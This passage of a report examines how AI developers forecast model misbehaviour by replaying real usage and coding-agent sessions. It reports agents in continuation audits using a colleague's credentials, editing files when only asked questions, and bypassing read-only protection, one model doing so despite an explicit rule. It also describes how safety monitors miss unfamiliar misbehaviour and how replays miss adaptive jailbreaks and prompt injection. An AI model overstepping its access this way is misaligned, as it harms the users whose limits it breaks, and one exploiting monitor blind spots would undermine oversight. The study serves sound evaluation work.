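The forecasts were least accurate for the behaviours most relevant to coding agents. For six such behaviours, including false claims about tools and about finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. The 37-fold figure probably comes from raw counts, in which a behaviour that never appears in the sample can produce a very large ratio. Either way,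 WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools, so it is a poor basis for forecasts about coding agents.

Public data may be more useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it judged misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, the automated audit tool, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. This is odd because Petri uses invented scenarios about serious misconduct, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether everyday failures predict serious ones or Petri's overall score mainly reflects everyday failures. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

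For coding, an evaluator can use public agent sessions or its own, such as the Claude Code logs that Souly and colleagues collected at their institute. Those logs are recent and complete, but they come from a single employer, and an unusual one.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses public sessions. An auditor model continues a session for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages, making up the tool results, and steering the work towards a chosen temptation. Lim and Neo also describe a related method called LURE, by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa (2026), which replays a real agent session and then adds a single request designed to test the model's alignment.

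The study continued 100 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat with each of three models in each of three scenarios, for 900 audits. In one scenario, the agent's own credentials don't work, but a colleague's credentials are in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to change is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the agent fails if it edits anything.

Results varied far more by scenario than by model. Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of audits, edited files in response to questions in 6% to 31%, and bypassed the read-only protection in 87% to 94%. Each of the three models had the highest rate in one scenario. An agent might reasonably assume that a file was made read-only by mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated that scenario with an explicit rule against changing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never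 bypassed the protection, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits.

The judge found the audits about as realistic as the original sessions. When it compared each type of transcript with other real sessions, it picked the audits as more realistic in 42% of pairs, the original sessions in 43%, and audits that the auditor invented from scratch in 29%. However, the judge read the whole transcript, including the real opening, which makes a near tie more likely than in OpenAI's test of the endings alone. The comparison also used only ten original sessions.

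Neither LURE nor Lim and Neo's method estimates how often a failure occurs in real use. Each test opens with a sample of real work, but the evaluator decides what happens next. A 90% rate of bypassing a locked file shows what agents do when they encounter one, but it doesn't measure how often developers' projects contain one.

Outsiders could come closer to a true replay by giving the new model the next real request in a SWE-chat session unchanged. Lim and Neo point out that SWE-chat links its messages to the state of the project, so an evaluator could restore the actual code, as OpenAI did. The result would still represent only developers who publish their sessions. Only the companies could check the result against private use, which is why Sheahan and Carroll urge them to compare public collections of agent sessions with their own data.

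### What a replay misses

Rare harms are the clearest gap. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of not appearing in a replay of 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations would help only with situations that the old traffic contains.

Old traffic also underrepresents new uses, such as work by Codex's fast-growing group of non-developers, and a more capable model may change what people ask for. Williams and colleagues tested the method only on successive models in the same series, and they warn against assuming that it would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

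Replay also misses how attackers adapt to the new model. A usage log contains only the attacks that people tried on the old model, and a replay ends before the attacker can respond to the new model's answer. Someone whose request for malware is refused may reword it ten times. Prompt injection poses a similar problem because a replayed coding session contains only the hostile files that the old agent opened. If the new agent opens a different file, the simulator has to generate its contents and may have no information suggesting that it should include an attack. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red-teaming for such reasons.

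Another limit is that the same grader produces the forecast and checks the outcome, so a kind of deception that it always misses would be missing from both, and the forecast would look accurate. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding sessions on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious misbehaviour. Over repeated runs, the monitor flagged 97.6% of them as serious. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged 95% of serious cases as at least moderate, but it flagged fewer than half as serious, and human reviewers mainly read the cases flagged as serious.

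OpenAI sells the models, and it also chose the behaviours, wrote the graders, made the forecasts and judged the results, using conversations that nobody outside the company can inspect. The team disclosed corrections that weakened its case, and registering forecasts in advance leaves less room for flattering adjustments. But registration helps only if the forecasts are later compared with what happened. By the time it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.
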